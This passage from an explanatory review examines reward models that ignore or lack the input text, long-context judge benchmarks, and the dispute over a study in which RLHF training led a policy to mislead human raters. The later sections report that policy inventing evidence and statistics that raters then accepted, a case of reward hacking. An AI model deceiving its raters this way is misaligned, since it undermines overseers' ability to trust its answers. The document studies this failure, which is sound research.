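However, changing the numbers in a problem altered the scores much more than deleting the problem did, so the reward model evidently compared the problem with the solution when it had both. A solution usually repeats the numbers it uses and shows its own mistakes, so a reward model can judge much of it without seeing the problem. A summary also restates its source, but a reward model can't tell from the summary alone whether a marriage proposal took place.

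Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DARM*, attribute the reward model's neglect of the context to training pairs in which response quality depends only weakly on that context. Raters who have not read the input are likely to produce many labels with the same effect. If they choose between two summaries of a book by tone, a reward model can predict their choices without using the book. Showing raters only part of the input can therefore train the reward model to ignore the text, in addition to producing wrong labels.

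### Training a reward model to use the input

Dou and colleagues' remedy, AttnRM, changes the training loss. They cut each conversation into segments of equal length and have a language model mark the segments needed to judge the response. The reward model then trains on

loss = −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) − 0.5A + 0.2U

where A is the average attention to the marked segments and U measures how unevenly the reward model spreads that attention. Without the last term, it could raise A by concentrating on a few words.

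AttnRM raised average accuracy on unfamiliar preference data from 58.8% to 60.7%. The improvement was clearer in the policies trained with it. On summaries of Reddit posts, a policy trained with AttnRM beat one trained with an ordinary reward model in 62% of comparisons and lost in 29%. On conversations, it won 36% to 38% and lost 20% to 22%, and the rest were ties. The larger advantage on summaries makes sense because judging a summary depends more on the source.

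These experiments used one base model and texts far shorter than a book. The method also relies on a language model to find the relevant segments, and much of the benefit disappeared when the researchers raised the reward model's attention to the whole context instead of to those segments. If the language model misses a decisive segment, training directs the reward model's attention elsewhere.

Liu and colleagues instead add a term based on conditional mutual information, which measures how much the score depends on the context when the response is held fixed. It is zero if a summary would get the same score whatever book it came with. The term makes scores depend on the input, but the reward model still has to learn from the labels which summary suits which book.

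Another remedy checks whether an answer is on topic, but an on-topic answer can still be wrong. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from the answer. A small reconstruction error suggests that the answer addresses the request. Using this error in training raised a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test with short inputs, from 83.2% to 86.8%. But the error alone picked the preferred answer over the rejected one only about half the time. It would probably not expose an invented confrontation in a summary of the inquiry report, because the summary would still be recognizably about that report.

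### Judges tested on long inputs

Tang and colleagues built Long-RewardBench to test reward models and model judges on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. A judge receives a question, a long text and two or more answers, and picks the better of two or ranks a larger set. The researchers first tested four judges on two kinds of task, using 150 pairs of answers per task in each of seven length ranges.

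On questions about a single document, one judge with 70 billion parameters was right nearly 100% of the time when the text was under 1,000 tokens. At 4,000 tokens, all four judges fell below 50% accuracy. None recovered consistently at greater lengths. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters scored 0% on long reasoning tasks at 128,000 tokens.

A judge that guesses between two answers should be right half the time, so a score of 0% must have another cause. Tang and colleagues describe two common failures:

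- The judge did not give its verdict in the required format, or gave one that ignored the text.
- The judge's explanation contradicted its verdict.

Suppose a judge gives a usable verdict on 60% of pairs and is right on 75% of those. If the unusable verdicts count as wrong, it scores 45%, although its usable verdicts are much better than guesses. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on long answers, not long inputs, but it shows how common format failures can be. On this benchmark, Selene-1-Mini, one of the four judges in the earlier test, gave invalid output 71.2% of the time when it scored answers individually and 7.9% of the time when it picked the best of several.

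The next table gives Tang and colleagues' results on the full benchmark. The overall average includes ranking tasks, where guessing succeeds less often. The middle column is the unweighted mean of the results on their seven types of pair.

| Judge | Overall average | Pairs of all types | Pairs of summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 37.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.9 | 58.8 | 57.5 |
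| Qwen2.5-72B | 42.7 | 64.5 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, before special training | 31.3 | 41.9 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, after special training | 43.9 | 61.3 | 68.0 |

The last row shows the best 8-billion-parameter judge, which was trained partly on labels that stronger models produced from selected passages. It gained 12.6 points overall but scored only 6.4 points above random choice. Some of its gain probably came from returning usable verdicts, since its score on pairs started below chance. Standard methods of extending a judge's context window worked less well, because they helped somewhat on long inputs but made the judge significantly worse on short ones.

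The benchmark's labels come from automatic metrics, not from people who read the texts. For summaries, the metric is ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. If a judge prefers an accurate summary in different wording to a less accurate one that shares more words with the reference, the benchmark counts the judge as wrong. Some of the low scores may therefore be due to wrong labels.

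Newer judges do much better. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested several on 216 items from the benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was right about 81% of the time, and its accuracy changed little as inputs grew longer. Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 72% and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 about 71%. The collapse at 4,000 tokens was therefore a weakness of the judges tested in 2025 and does not apply to all model judges.

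The 81% agreement is also evidence about how accurate the labels are. If GPT-5.6's errors were unrelated to the errors in the labels, the model and the labels could agree that often only if each was right at least 81% of the time. Bad labels would then explain only part of the 2025 scores. But the 216 items may not be typical of the benchmark, and a judge and a metric could both favor familiar wording. People who have read the texts would have to check a sample to settle this.

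Longer inputs still make small judges less accurate. Kev-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, returns a probability for each option without writing any text, so it can't fail by writing a verdict in the wrong format. But its accuracy fell from 78.0% at 4,000 tokens to about 58% at 8,000. At 64,000 tokens it was 44.4%, though that figure comes from nine items.

### The dispute over models that mislead raters

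None of these tests shows what happens to people when a policy trains against a reward model that does not see the input. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this, although it presents the experiment as a test of ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback. A 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 answered two-choice questions about QuALITY stories, like those in the debate experiments, and wrote an argument for each answer it chose.

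They trained this policy with two reward models. The general one was trained on 38,716 preferences between chatbot replies, given by users of the website Chatbot Arena. The task-specific one was trained on human judgments from Khan and colleagues' experiments with debaters and consultants.

To measure the effect, 35 raters judged answers the policy gave before and after training. They could read the story but had only three minutes per question. They earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. The false positive rates below cover questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

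| | General, before | General, after | Task-specific, before | Task-specific, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' error rate | 40.8% | 48.2% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| False positive rate | 46.7% | 70.2% | 41.0% | 65.1% |

After training, the policy's answers were hardly more often right, but raters accepted more of them. With the task-specific reward model, raters ended up less accurate than random guessing. They used the full three minutes both before and after training, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. The trained policy argued more consistently, and raters found its invented evidence more convincing. In one argument about open-access publishing, it made up economic statistics, and a rater cited them as a reason to agree.

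As a check, the researchers rewarded the policy only for correct answers. It became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled raters much less often. So the faulty reward caused most of the problem, not reinforcement learning itself. That problem resembles the deceptive inflation that Lang and colleagues describe.

The dispute is about why the reward was faulty. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reran the original code and noticed that the trained policy gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. They traced this to what the models received:

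- During training of the policy, neither reward model received the story. Each saw only the question, the two answers and the policy's argument.
- The software cut the policy's copy of the story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of these shortened stories did not contain enough information to settle the question.

A policy that answered every remaining question correctly and guessed on the others would be right only 56% to 57% of the time. Greater accuracy could therefore add little to the policy's score, and the main way to raise it was to sound convincing.

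Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model and gave the full story to both models. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, had the policy reason before answering, and made some smaller corrections. In another run, they kept the other changes but withheld the story again.

| Setup | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | about 52% | about 50% |
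| All changes, with the full story | 49% | 72% |
| Other changes, with the story withheld | not stated | little above chance |

The paper's appendix describes a rise from 36% to 70% during training. Comparing the last two rows gives good evidence that access to the story caused the difference in accuracy.

The run without the story also did not reproduce the original drop in accuracy, so that drop depended partly on the older model or the way it answered. Chandna and colleagues count this as reward hacking disappearing, since they define reward hacking as reward rising while accuracy falls. But Wen and colleagues' main finding was that raters approved more answers while accuracy barely changed. A policy can become more persuasive without becoming less accurate, and only a test with raters could show whether this policy became more persuasive.

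Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld information deliberately. Raters with little time can't check a long text, and the judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments had not seen the stories either. Wen and colleagues added that popular training software often cuts inputs short, and that companies with less computing power may still have to do so.

The reply is only partly convincing. The judges in Khan and colleagues' study could see which quotations were genuine, and in debates they also saw a case for the other answer. A reward model trained on their decisions without the story or this evidence can't learn what made those decisions right.

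A table in the paper's appendix lists the reward models' inputs, and the story isn't among them, so Chandna and colleagues go slightly too far when they object that the paper never mentions this design. But the main text calls the method standard, and few readers would guess from the table that the reward model had no way to check an answer against the story.

The re-examination had no human raters, and it did not test the task-specific reward model, which had produced the larger rise in raters' errors. It also did not repeat the paper's programming experiment, in which raters' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. In that experiment, the software truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to check. The researchers could not easily repeat a run on an academic budget, because a single run on the stories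 took eight large processors about three days. They don't dispute that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, only that this experiment shows how often ordinary training does so.

### Who needs the input

Both studies are about missing information, but what a missing input does to training depends on who lacks it.

If the reward model reads the full input but the rater doesn't, the labels still contain the errors described in the previous section. The reward model can still do better than any one rater. Suppose each rater checks a few random pages of a book and rejects summaries that contradict them. The reward model could learn to penalize contradictions, including contradictions of pages no rater opened. But if raters catch too few errors for the labels to favor accurate summaries, giving the reward model the whole book won't correct that.

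If the raters and the policy have the input but the reward model doesn't, accurate labels lose much of their value, because the reward model can't connect them to the facts that justified them. The policy could still answer correctly, but training does little to encourage it. The LongReward experiments come closest to testing this case. A reward model without access to the long texts still improved the policies' answers, though by less than a judge that used the texts. Nobody measured whether training with that reward model also made the policies' wrong answers more convincing.

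If the reward model has the input but the policy doesn't, the reward model can penalize made-up claims, but the policy can't learn to answer correctly. It could learn to say that it doesn't know, if the task allows that. Wen and colleagues' policy had to choose A or B, so it could only guess on most questions.

In the experiment, the reward model received none of the story and the policy received about a tenth of it. The raters who then judged the answers had the whole story but only three minutes to use it. This is good evidence that a policy trained this way can mislead people who have the text but not the time to read it. It doesn't show that the policy would also mislead them if both models had the text during training. In the re-examination, both models received the story at once, so the results can't show how much each model needed it.

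Neither study tests the setup that developers of models with long context windows are most likely to use, in which the policy and the reward model both receive the whole input but the labels come from raters who saw only part of it. The general reward model was trained on people's choices between chatbot replies, not on hurried judgments about stories. A direct test would train a reward model on three-minute judgments, give the full stories to both the reward model and the policy, and have new raters judge the answers.
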